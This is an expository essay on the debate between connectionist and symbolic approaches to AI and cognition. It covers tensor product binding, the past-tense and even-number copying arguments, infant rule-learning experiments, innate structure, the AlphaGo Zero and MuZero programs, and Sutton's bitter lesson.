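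Critics attacked the third premise first. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that connectionists had tried many times to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The second premise also has a weakness, which the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in the 1990s. A programmer can write a symbolic system whose grammar accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Symbols make systematicity easy to achieve but don't guarantee it, so if the fourth premise demands a guarantee, symbolic theories fail to meet it too.

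### Smolensky's answer in four units

Paul Smolensky, who had worked with Rumelhart and McClelland, gave the most precise reply. His 1990 paper on tensor product variable binding shows how a network can represent who loves whom without a separate unit for either person. Each person is a list of numbers, and so is each role:

- John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1)
- lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1)

Adding John's list to Mary's gives (4, 3) regardless of who loves whom, so the representation must also include their roles. Multiplying each number in a person's list by each number in a role's list binds the person to the role, which takes four units. Adding the two bindings together represents the whole thought.

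| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **John loves Mary** | **4** | **−2** | **3** | **1** |
| Mary as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as loved | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mary loves John** | **4** | **2** | **3** | **−1** |

The two thoughts now have different patterns, and the network can recover the parts. To find the lover in the first thought, it multiplies the values of units 1 and 2 by the numbers for "lover", adds the results, and divides by 2, which gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The same operation on units 3 and 4 gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is John. Recovery is exact here because the two role lists are at right angles to each other. Nested thoughts such as "Sue believes that John loves Mary" require many more units, since each further level multiplies the number needed.

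Smolensky considered this an alternative to symbols, not merely a way to implement them. In his view, the system's exact laws are about numbers, and the symbolic description approximates those laws.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in the same year. They argued that when a symbolic system has the thought "John loves Mary", the symbol for John is physically present and can have effects. In Smolensky's pattern (4, −2, 3, 1), no unit is reserved for John. The part that represents him can only be calculated from the pattern, and they held that such a part cannot cause anything. They added that showing how a network could be systematic misses the point, because one could just as well build an unsystematic network.

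Their first argument looks weak given the numbers above. Reversing the signs of units 2 and 4 turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", and the same operation swaps lover and loved for any two people. A network can do this with four fixed connections and without first extracting John, so the structure does affect what happens. But Marcus counts an operation that works for every possible filler of a role as an operation over variables, so by his definition Smolensky's network manipulates symbols. That leaves it on the second horn of the dilemma, though only for someone who accepts such a broad definition.

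The second argument has held up better. Smolensky chose the roles and the binding operation himself, so his construction does not show that a network would learn them. Other connectionists built models, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge. Researchers have since studied the question experimentally by testing whether trained networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

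### The past tense since 2000

The dispute over verbs turned to how uniform regular inflection is. A single rule for all stems predicts that a verb's sound and meaning make no difference and that children acquire the rule suddenly. McClelland and Patterson argued in 2002 that the evidence went against these predictions and supported networks, because children acquire the regular past tense gradually and both sound and meaning affect it. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes then found in 2003 that people rate the regular past tense of an invented verb more highly if the verb resembles a group of verbs that are reliably regular. They explained this with many overlapping rules of different strengths. Their results count against the single rule in Marcus and Pinker's hybrid without favoring neural networks.

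Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had "won", but they were sure that the study of language had absorbed the ideas behind the 1986 model and that many researchers now paid more attention to the statistics of what people hear.

Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revisited the dispute in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). Their encoder-decoder network reads a verb one sound at a time and produces the past tense the same way, so it doesn't need triples and can easily tell "albal" from "albalbal". Trained on several thousand English verbs, it learned nearly all of them, including the irregular ones, and correctly inflected about 99 percent of the regular verbs they had held back for testing. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that modern networks escape most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. Their conclusion holds for the practical criticism that a network cannot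 reliably inflect a new regular verb.

They also claimed that the network treats invented verbs much as people do, but this claim held up less well. In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater retrained the network from different random starting weights and found that its agreement with human judgments varied from run to run. When they treated each run as one person and pooled the results, the network still matched people less well than Albright and Hayes's rules did.

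German plurals are a harder test than English, where the regular ending is also by far the most common one. Marcus and colleagues had argued in 1995 that the German plural "-s" acts as the default although few nouns take it, so a learner that followed the most common pattern would get it wrong. Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez tested an encoder-decoder network on German plurals in 2020. The network favored the most frequent ending and did not extend the rarer ones as German speakers do. But the speakers varied a good deal, and two endings behaved like defaults, which doesn't neatly fit a single rule either.

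The question has come up again with large language models. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), studied how the open model GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns, which is word formation rather than inflection but raises the same issue. Adjectives in "-ish" regularly take "-ness", while those in "-ive" may take "-ness" or "-ity". A rule-based model and a model that works by analogy with stored words predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the regular adjectives, but the analogy model did much better for the variable ones. Even on regular patterns, GPT-J was sensitive to how often particular words had occurred in its training data, whereas a rule would apply regardless of frequency.

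Connectionists can now say, as they could not in 1988, that a network with no built-in past-tense rule inflects new regular verbs almost perfectly, and that GPT-J gets regular words right apparently without following a rule. Pinker, Prince and Marcus can still say that the 1986 network did not explain how children learn, and that success on English verbs doesn't show that people learn them in the same way. "High-sticked" and "mice-eater" also support their case, because the sound of a word cannot explain why people accept these forms. Their weakest claim is that one uniform rule handles every regular verb, since people's judgments of regular forms depend on what the verb sounds like.

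## Why does Marcus think that intelligence needs operations over variables?

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) turned from English verbs to a much simpler function, f(x) = x, which copies its input. He argued that the way backpropagation adjusts weights prevented the networks most popular among connectionists from learning to copy as people do.

### Training on even numbers

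The network has four input units, a layer of hidden units and four output units. Each number is a row of four binary digits worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 1010 is ten, and odd numbers are those that end in 1. The network has to reproduce its input at the output, and all its training examples are even:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

When Marcus asked people what output goes with 1111, they answered 1111. In the simulations he describes in *Relations between Variables*, the network generally produced 1110.

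He also tried this with ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them easily learned to copy them. A network trained only on the even ones did not copy the odd ones correctly, even when he changed the number of hidden units or layers, the step size or the order of the examples.

The network's answer is logical, because the examples fit "copy all four digits" and "copy the first three and write 0" equally well. In decimal, someone who has seen 2 → 2, 4 → 4, 6 → 6 and 8 → 8 could answer 7 → 6 by assuming that the rule subtracts one from odd numbers. Marcus accepted this, but objected that the network is a poor model of people because it follows the second rule, while people choose the first.

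### Why the last digit stays at 0

For a weight w between a hidden unit and an output unit, backpropagation uses this formula:

change in w = η · (t − o) · o(1 − o) · h

As in Rosenblatt's rule, t is the target, o is the output and η is the step size, while h is the signal from the hidden unit. The factor o(1 − o) comes from the S-shaped function g that most such networks used. For a weight v between an input unit and a hidden unit, the formula is

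change in v = η · d · x

where x is the input signal and d is the share of the error that backpropagation assigns to the hidden unit.

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so x is 0 for the last input unit throughout training. The product η · d · x is then also 0, so the weights from this unit never change from their random starting values. Marcus calls this input independence.

The last output unit learns only to stay off. Suppose it gives 0.5 in response to 1010, while a hidden unit sends it a signal of 1. Its target is 0, so with η = 1 the weight from that hidden unit changes by (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.125. If the first output unit also gives 0.5, its weight from the same hidden unit changes by +0.125, because its target is 1. Over many examples the first output unit has to learn to match the first input, because its target is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, while the last unit's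 target is never 1. The formula for changing one output unit's weights doesn't include the other units' targets, so the last unit gains nothing from what the first three have learned about copying. Marcus calls this output independence.

The output units influence one another a little through the hidden layer, because all of them contribute to d. Marcus replied that each output unit still has to learn its own connections to the hidden units, however useful those hidden units have become. Adding hidden layers doesn't remove this last step.

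Many settings of the weights in Marcus's network would let it copy all sixteen numbers, but training on even numbers doesn't lead to them. This differs from the case of a single threshold unit, which can't compute XOR with any weights.

### New combinations and new features

Marcus locates this failure outside what he calls the training space. An input is inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. After training on 101 and 011, for example, 111 is inside because each position has already held a 1. If a network trains only on even binary numbers, 1111 is outside because the last position has never held a 1.

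The problem arises for functions that require a new output for every new input. A network can handle many new inputs by assigning them to a familiar category, as when it labels an unfamiliar handwritten 7. This doesn't work for copying, because the correct output is as new as the input. Marcus thinks such functions are everywhere in language and thought. For example, the child of a Mr. Bfltspk has the surname Bfltspk.

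Hinton's family-tree network of 1986 could generalize to new facts about people in its training data, but not to new people. It learned facts such as "Penny is the mother of Victoria and Arthur", with one unit for each person. Hinton trained it on 100 of 104 facts, and it got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. A new person would need a new unit with untrained weights. Someone who hears that Cain's sibling is Abel can infer that Abel's sibling is Cain, but the network cannot do this for people it was not trained on.

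Marcus ran a similar test on a network designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. It keeps track of earlier words by feeding a copy of its hidden units' activity back in at each step. Marcus trained it on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". People complete "a blicket is a ..." with "blicket", but the network never did. It predicted "rose" or "tulip" in some runs and no word strongly in others.

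In another experiment, the network learned from four sentences in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan. Given "John blickets ...", it predicted "Mary" and "Susan" about equally, as a person might. Marcus then trained it further on "John blickets Susan", and it gradually predicted "Mary" less strongly. He concluded that it had never learned that any name could go there. That conclusion is a little too harsh, because someone who had heard only "John blickets Susan" might also expect "Susan" next time while still accepting "Mary" as grammatical, and Elman's network had only one output for both judgments.

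More experience of the same kind doesn't help, because a network that learns "an X is an X" for 999 words still fails on the thousandth. Knowing the neglected digit from another task isn't enough either. Marcus trained a network to copy all the ten-digit numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse the even ones, but it did not learn to reverse the odd ones. But people who see that W X H becomes H X W, and H K X becomes X K H, readily guess that S O C becomes C O S.

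People don't always generalize this freely. In a 1996 experiment, participants pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. The participants adjusted their movements most at those locations, and less at locations farther away. Marcus accepts that a network with independent weights may be a good model of such skills.

The training space can differ from the training distribution, though Marcus equated them in 2020. Suppose a network trains only on even numbers that do not start with 11. The number 1100 is outside the training distribution but inside the training space, because the first two digits have each been 1 in some example. The weight formula gives no reason to expect failure here. Marcus wrote in 1998 that networks can succeed or fail inside the training space, depending on their design and the task. His proof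 about untrained units doesn't explain failures on new combinations of familiar parts.

### Other ways to write the numbers

The result also depends on how the network represents its inputs, as Marcus has said since 1998. If a single unit represents the whole number, as in the small network for y = x + 2, the network copies both odd and even numbers. Marcus adds that the drawback of this reliability is that such a network cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as the names and numbers in a phone book.

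*Relations between Variables* extends Marcus's claim to networks that use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, but the claim doesn't hold for all of them. If a network's units have no thresholds and use a function for which g(−s) = −g(s), reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of every output. Since 1111 is 0000 with every digit flipped, a network of this kind that copies 0000 must also copy 1111. Flipping every digit of an even number gives an odd one, so if the network has learned to copy all eight even numbers, it also copies all eight odd ones. It can do this because of a symmetry in its design, not because it has learned that all digits work alike. If its training examples had all ended in 00, nothing would guarantee the right answer for 1101.

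Connectionists suggested another remedy: describing each item by many features, so that a new item would be a combination of familiar ones. Marcus replied that some new items would still have new features, and that overlapping codes become ambiguous when a network has to represent two items at once. Suppose the family-tree network represents Arthur by units 1 and 2, Victoria by 3 and 4, Penny by 1 and 3, and Mike by 2 and 4. To answer that Penny's children are Arthur and Victoria, it has to switch on all four units, but that pattern also represents Penny and Mike.

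This objection is stronger against the networks of the 1990s than against today's language models. Today's models split unfamiliar words into pieces that occurred in training, so "blicket" doesn't need a new unit. They also produce these pieces one at a time, so they don't have to express several answers in one overlapping pattern.

### One weight for every digit

A small change to the original network solves the even-number problem. Instead of giving each output unit its own weights, the designer lets a single weight w and a single constant b serve all four positions:

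output in position i = g(w · input in position i + b)

The last digit still contributes nothing to the training of w, because it is always 0. But the other three digits train w, and the last position uses the same value. With w = 10 and b = −5, for example, a 1 in any position gives an output of 0.99 and a 0 gives 0.01. After rounding, the output for 1111 is 1111.

Engineers already knew this technique in 1998. LeCun had described it for images in 1989 under the name convolution. As Marcus explained in 2018, it builds in the assumption that a circle in the top left of a picture is the same thing as a circle in the bottom right, even if no training image had one there.

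Critics of Marcus's early drafts proposed a similar network, with one input unit, one output unit, and a "moving window" that passed the digits through it one by one. Marcus answered that this network goes through the same steps as a short program, "repeat for each digit: copy the digit". He therefore called it an implementation of a symbolic algorithm, and he added that the device that moves the window performs most of the task. Convolution needs no such device, because it processes all positions in parallel. But Marcus says a computer also copies a variable in parallel, so he could count convolution as symbol manipulation for the same reason.

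Weight sharing doesn't refute Marcus's proof, which covers only networks in which each weight learns independently, but it does undermine his broader conclusion. He wrote that only a system with innate machinery for symbol manipulation can extend such functions to new cases, and that backpropagation can never learn to detect correlations between variables. Yet the network with shared weights learns by ordinary backpropagation. Its designer built in only the assumption that every position follows the same rule, which is much less than a full set of symbolic tools. The network still had to learn to copy, since it could just as easily have learned to turn every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1.

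Still, the network did not learn that assumption itself, and Marcus argued that it could not. The assumption is also narrow. A unit that receives one digit at a time can copy or invert a string but cannot reverse it, because reversal moves digits from one position to another. A person can learn reversal from only two examples. To learn copying, inverting and reversing from a few examples each, a network would need something more general than this kind of weight sharing.

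Marcus's argument could also become impossible to refute. If he labels every successful network an implementation of symbol manipulation, no success can count against him. He denied that his argument was a tautology and proposed that a network implements a symbolic program if it makes the same predictions as the program and its intermediate states correspond to the program's. This test is fair as long as somebody specifies the program before looking inside the network. Otherwise, a determined critic can probably find some program that fits.

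### "Ga ti ga"

Adults who solve puzzles about letters may be reasoning deliberately, and many connectionists were willing to accept that such reasoning uses rules. Marcus wanted evidence that people generalize in this way without deliberate reasoning, so he and three colleagues tested seven-month-old infants. They published the results in 1999.

Each infant listened to about two minutes of synthetic speech. In the first experiment, half the infants heard three-syllable strings with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". The others heard ABB strings, such as "ga ti ti". The test strings used only new syllables, as in "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". While each test string repeated, a light flashed beside the speaker, and the experimenters timed how long the infant looked at the light. They expected infants who had learned a pattern to look longer when a string broke it.

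The researchers ran two more experiments to rule out simpler explanations. Infants in the first experiment might have learned a sequence of sound features, such as a voiced consonant like "g" followed by an unvoiced one like "t". In the second experiment, the features that distinguished the test syllables did not vary in the training syllables. Infants might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so the third experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both do.

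| Experiment | Patterns | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, sound features controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

Saffran and colleagues showed in 1996 that infants track how often one syllable follows another. Those statistics could not help infants with Marcus's task, because none of the test syllables had occurred in training. Elman's network failed the task in Marcus's simulations, whether he gave it one unit per syllable or a set of sound features. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn in at least two ways, by tracking statistics and by extracting rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

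### The connectionists reply

By Marcus's count, researchers proposed at least nine models of the infants' behavior in less than a year. McClelland and David Plaut questioned the conclusion without building a model. They agreed with Marcus that a network can generalize to a new input only if that input activates some of the same units as old inputs. But they pointed out that the overlap can arise in the hidden layers, where networks can learn what to represent. Infants might, for instance, register whether each syllable is the same as the one before. AAB then becomes "same, different" and ABB becomes "different, same", whatever the syllables are, and ordinary statistical learning can distinguish the two patterns.

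Marcus would count such a comparison as an operation over variables, since it has to work for any two syllables. He made the same point about a model by Michael Gasser and Eliana Colunga, which has units that measure how similar two items are. The two sides had come close on this point, since both needed a device that detects sameness between arbitrary syllables. They still disagreed about whether infants are born with it and whether to call it symbolic.

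Mark Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to recognise repeated syllables by telling it after each example whether there had been a repetition. It could then distinguish the patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that they had merely hidden the rule in the teacher, which had to apply "if x = y, then output 1, else output 0" to every pair. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’*, answered that feedback that follows a rule doesn't put a rule into the network. The network might do the task by similarity alone.

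Seidenberg and Elman were right that the network itself did not implement a rule, and Marcus agreed in his reply. But the infants in the experiment had no teacher to tell them which syllables were repeated. Seidenberg and Elman said their model was not meant to show how infants acquire this information, only that the information would be enough to produce the behavior. That leaves open how an infant could get it without already being able to compare any two syllables.

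Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes came closer to an alternative. They added a second hidden layer to Elman's network and froze the weights between the two hidden layers before the test. The network could then learn to map the new syllables onto the internal codes it had formed for the old ones. It didn't predict new strings correctly at first, but after training on "ga ti ga" it learned "wo fe wo" faster than "wo fe fe". Altmann and Dienes argued that the infants' behavior might reflect the same difference in learning speed.

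Marcus conceded that this could also explain the original results, so he and Shoba Bandi Rao looked for a case where the two explanations predicted different results. In their simulation, the network first learned ABA strings and then the new string "wo fe wo". It had learned to predict "wo" at the end, so it treated "fe wo wo" as more familiar than "fe wo fe", although only "fe wo fe" has the pattern ABA. Infants did the opposite and looked longer at "fe wo wo", as they would if they had learned the pattern. This is better evidence for Marcus than the original experiment because it distinguishes between the two explanations.

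Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin used an existing network that had learned to find word boundaries in speech. The network found the words 80 percent of the time in strings that broke the pattern and 75 percent of the time in strings that followed it. They suggested that this difference would make the pattern-breaking strings stand out more to infants. Marcus replied that they had not shown the difference to be statistically significant. He also noted that the infants had heard a quarter-second pause between syllables, so finding the boundaries should not have been difficult.

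Other models succeeded in ways that Marcus counted as support for his view. Thomas Shultz used one unit for each position in the string and represented syllables by numbers, with "ga" as 1, "li" as 3 and "ni" as 7, so each unit worked as a variable. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus made the most useful comparison by testing a model with and without a component that stores recent items and compares them with the current one. Only the version with this component matched the infants' behavior.

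Marcus concluded from these cases that the models that succeed are the ones that contain operations over variables. The pattern is suggestive but weaker than it sounds, because he classified the models himself after seeing how they worked. His summary table also shows only one of the five models with such operations as definitely generalizing to new syllables, and he marks the other four "probably yes".

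Raquel Alhama and Willem Zuidema reviewed this literature in 2019 and found the debate still unsettled after twenty years. They thought the debate had focused too much on networks that start from nothing, since a seven-month-old brings both prior wiring and months of experience to the experiment. In their own 2018 study, they gave a network a built-in memory for recent inputs and trained it beforehand on constantly changing stimuli. It learned a general identity rule only when they did both. So experience can contribute more than Marcus's simulations suggested, but in this case it was not enough without some built-in structure.

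### How solid is the infant evidence?

Marcus has cited a 2012 study by Judit Gervain and colleagues as a sign that newborns can do similar computations. The researchers used light sensors on the scalp to track blood flow in newborns' brains as they listened to syllables. The babies' brains responded differently to strings with and without a repetition, and to repetitions at the start and at the end. This suggests that people can detect sameness between syllables from birth. But the newborns had no pattern to learn and then apply to new syllables, so the result fits McClelland and Plaut's sameness detector as well as it fits a rule.

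In a 2019 meta-analysis, Hugh Rabagliati, Brock Ferguson and Casey Lew-Williams combined 63 experiments on repetition patterns, with 1,318 infants. They found that infants learned such patterns most reliably from material that was meaningful to them, such as speech, and less reliably from sounds such as musical tones. A rule over variables should apply to tones as readily as to syllables, so the difference shows that infants' generalization depends more on the material than Marcus's equation y = x + 2 would suggest. It doesn't refute him, because infants may need to pay attention to a signal before they look for rules in it.

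The original experiment has also been hard to repeat. Geambașu, van Renswoude and colleagues tried to extend it and then to replicate it closely in *Rule learning in infants in the speech and general auditory domains*. Geambașu later led a larger replication, published in 2023, in which four laboratories tested 96 seven-month-olds using the original recordings and method. The infants showed no difference in looking time between strings that kept the pattern and strings that broke it. This result deserves considerable weight because the 1999 experiments had only 16 infants each. However, a null result from looking times cannot prove that infants did not learn the pattern.

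If infants cannot extend abstract patterns to new items, Marcus loses his best-known evidence that this ability appears early and without deliberate reasoning. His argument about copying would be unaffected, because it depends only on adults having the ability and networks with independent weights lacking it.

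## How much must be built in before learning starts?

The network that copied odd numbers after training only on even ones could do so because its designer made every position share one weight. Every learning system starts with some such assumption, and AI researchers disagree about how many they should put in. In his 2018 paper on innateness, Marcus proposed a formula for thinking about this:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

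Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge, and e for experience. In a machine, "innate" means whatever the programmers supply before training. For the network that reads handwritten digits, a includes backpropagation, r includes the choice of one input unit per pixel and one output unit per digit, k is close to zero, and e is the labelled pictures. Marcus doesn't specify the function f, and nobody has a unit for measuring a or r. The formula can therefore be used to classify what goes into a system, but not to predict how well the system will perform.

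In these terms, a blank slate is a system in which r and k are zero and a is close to zero, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Experience has to supply everything else. The philosopher John Locke described the mind this way in the seventeenth century, comparing it to white paper.

Nobody can build a completely blank slate. Marcus cites David Wolpert's 1996 No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. The even numbers, for example, fitted two different rules, so a learner that settles on one must already have been biased towards it. Stuart Geman and colleagues had made a similar point in 1992. The disagreement is therefore over what to build in and how much.

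Marcus thinks evolution built a great deal into animals. Newborn chicks, for example, seem to recognise faces. He also cites a study from 2000 in which the basic structure of the newborn brain formed even though its neurons could not pass signals, and his own experiments on rule learning in infants. But he treats how much machines need built in as a separate question.

### Ten candidates

Marcus debated that question with LeCun at New York University on 5 October 2017. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, its announcement of the event, compared the two sides to nativists and empiricists in cognitive science. Nativists believe that the brain relies on much innate machinery for particular domains, and empiricists that it relies mainly on general mechanisms for learning. Marcus brought a list of ten things that he thought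 AI systems might need from the start:

1. representations of objects
2. structured, algebraic representations
3. operations over variables
4. a distinction between types and tokens, such as cats in general and Felix
5. a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals
6. a way of representing the affordances of objects, meaning what one can do with them
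7. spatiotemporal contiguity, meaning connectedness in space and time
8. causality
9. translational invariance, or treating a thing as the same wherever it appears
10. a capacity for cost-benefit analysis

The list roughly combines the computational tools that Marcus had argued for in *The Algebraic Mind* with concepts from the work of Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist who studies infants. Spelke believes that people are born with a few systems of "core knowledge". In an email that Marcus quotes, she names six, which deal with objects and their motions, agents and their goals, social beings, approximate number, the geometry of navigation, and the geometry of recognising objects. She doubts that there are many more, because an infant with many systems would struggle to choose which to use. Marcus later decided that his own list was too short, because it left out time and perhaps the ability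 to infer what others intend.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who moderated, pressed LeCun about the list, and LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate. His answer is surprising for the ninth, translational invariance, because convolution, the technique LeCun is best known for, builds it in. Marcus also points out that LeCun wrote in 1989 that networks generalize better as their designers build in more knowledge of the task.

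LeCun explained his view more fully in a February 2018 discussion with the Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning. According to See (2018), who moderated it, Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data. LeCun called it a "necessary evil" because any assumption will be wrong for some of the data. He argued that the brain has no innate convolution and still learns to detect edges much as a convolutional network does. He claimed that a network without such constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. He guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years.

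LeCun accepted that the systems of 2018 needed built-in structure and predicted that better learning methods would make it unnecessary. This position is easier to defend than a belief in blank slates, and researchers can test it by removing structure from a system that works.

### What AlphaGo Zero started with

The best evidence for building in very little came from DeepMind's programs for board games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers wrote that it had started "tabula rasa", Latin for "blank slate".

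AlphaGo Zero has two main parts, a neural network and a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability P for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree it tries the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

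Q is the average estimate for the positions the search has reached through this move, N is the number of times it has tried the move, T is the number of times it has tried all moves from this position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A eight times and move B once, so T is 9 and √T is 3. If A has Q = 0.50 and P = 0.6, its score is 0.50 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.70. If B has Q = 0.45 and P = 0.2, its score is 0.45 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.75. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average estimate, because it has tried B only once.

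After 1,600 such explorations, AlphaGo Zero plays a move the search has tried often. The network then trains to predict which moves the search favored and who won the game. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

Marcus denied that this was a blank slate. Programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules of Go and the layout of the board. They had put in convolutional layers, which suit Go because many patterns of stones mean much the same thing anywhere on the board. They had also put in a procedure that used the symmetry of the board, since rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change who is winning. He therefore counted AlphaGo Zero as a hybrid of the kind he had been advocating. (He calls the whole family of programs "AlphaStar", a name DeepMind later gave to a program that plays the video game StarCraft.)

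DeepMind was open about all of this. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they gave the program, including the rules, a scoring method, the 19-by-19 grid and the symmetries. The list omits tree search because it covers only what a programmer would have to replace for a different game. By "tabula rasa" they meant that the program had no human games to learn from and no advice on strategy. Marcus took the phrase literally, to mean almost no innate algorithms, representations or knowledge (a, r and k near zero), and in that sense he was right that the program was not a blank slate.

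But DeepMind had shown that a Go program could play better without built-in human knowledge of strategy (k). AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The two programs had the same network design and search, but Master also had handcrafted features and was first trained on human games, which gave it knowledge of Go strategy that people had gathered over thousands of years.

Marcus argued that the remaining structure mattered mainly by comparing AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games. That program received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and it had no tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go, failed, and not reported the failure. He had no evidence for this, and his inference from it, that the extra structure explains AlphaGo Zero's success, is weak without a proper test.

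DeepMind had run such a test for tree search. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. The network alone was almost as strong as the original AlphaGo, which had a rating of 3,144 and had beaten the European champion. But the network had learned from the moves that search chose, so even this result depended on tree search.

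The symmetries mattered less. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm. AlphaZero left out the symmetry procedure because chess and shogi boards are not symmetrical in this way. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40, but it had trained on 21 million games of Go, more than four times as many, so extra experience may have made up for the missing structure.

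Marcus saw an irony in the role of tree search in AlphaZero, since nativists had long argued that children need innate machinery for handling trees in order to learn language. The comparison is weak because a tree of possible moves is different from the tree of phrases in a sentence, and Marcus himself thinks that people probably learn to search through moves in a game. AlphaZero is evidence that built-in search helps a machine play chess, but it is little evidence of what children are born with.

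### The bitter lesson

Marcus's opponents usually appeal to Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This is satisfying and helps at first, but later the program stops improving, and a rival method that makes better use of computing power overtakes it. The rival's advantage grows as computing power gets cheaper.

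He gives four examples. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later with search and self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features researchers had specified.

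Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, above all search and learning. He names space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries as things they should leave out. He and Marcus disagree here, because several of these are on Marcus's list or close to it. Both accept building in tree search. Sutton praises it as a general method and Marcus counts it as symbol manipulation, so AlphaZero fits both men's theories.

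Sutton's history oversimplifies the record. Silver and colleagues explain that strong chess programs like Deep Blue judged positions by features that grandmasters had handcrafted, such as king safety and pawn structure. Deep Blue therefore shows that extensive search can beat an approach that relies more on knowledge and less on search, but not that knowledge was useless. Sutton also concedes that modern vision networks still build in convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

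Marcus replied in 2020 that all of Sutton's examples come from closed-ended domains. Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise it millions of times. Nobody could have practised for the Apollo 13 mission, where engineers had to improvise a repair to an air filter before the astronauts ran out of air. Marcus argued that common sense is open-ended in the same way, and that computing power alone had produced only patchy results. He gave the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could not keep track of where someone had left their dry cleaning. Much larger language models now handle such questions easily, so the distinction between closed and open domains supports his position less than it did in 2020. It still offers some support when a problem cannot be practised and has no clear score.

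Sutton told *Nature* in November 2025 that the bitter lesson "still applies to today's AI" and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The article, republished by Scientific American as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample because it combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of moves. By the standard of Sutton's 2019 essay, though, tree search is a general method, so Stockfish does not contradict his view. His objection makes most sense as an objection to manual crafting. A symbolic component can be as general as search or as specific as a table of chess openings, and the bitter lesson counts only against the specific kind.

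### Taking structure out

Marcus uses the term "reductive" for the strategy of starting with a system that works and removing as much innate structure as possible. He objects that a small set of innate parts that is enough for board games may not be enough for anything else. He also argues that a smaller set is not always better, since a baby ibex on the side of a cliff should not have to learn to walk by trial and error. Even so, removing parts is the most direct way to find out which ones a system needs.

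*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that DeepMind built to plan without being given the rules of the game. When AlphaZero explores a line of play, a simulator supplies the board position after each move, the legal moves, and whether the game has ended. MuZero instead turns the current position into a list of numbers and uses a network to predict how these numbers change with each imagined move. The numbers have to be useful for predicting rewards, good moves and the eventual winner, but they don't have to describe a board.

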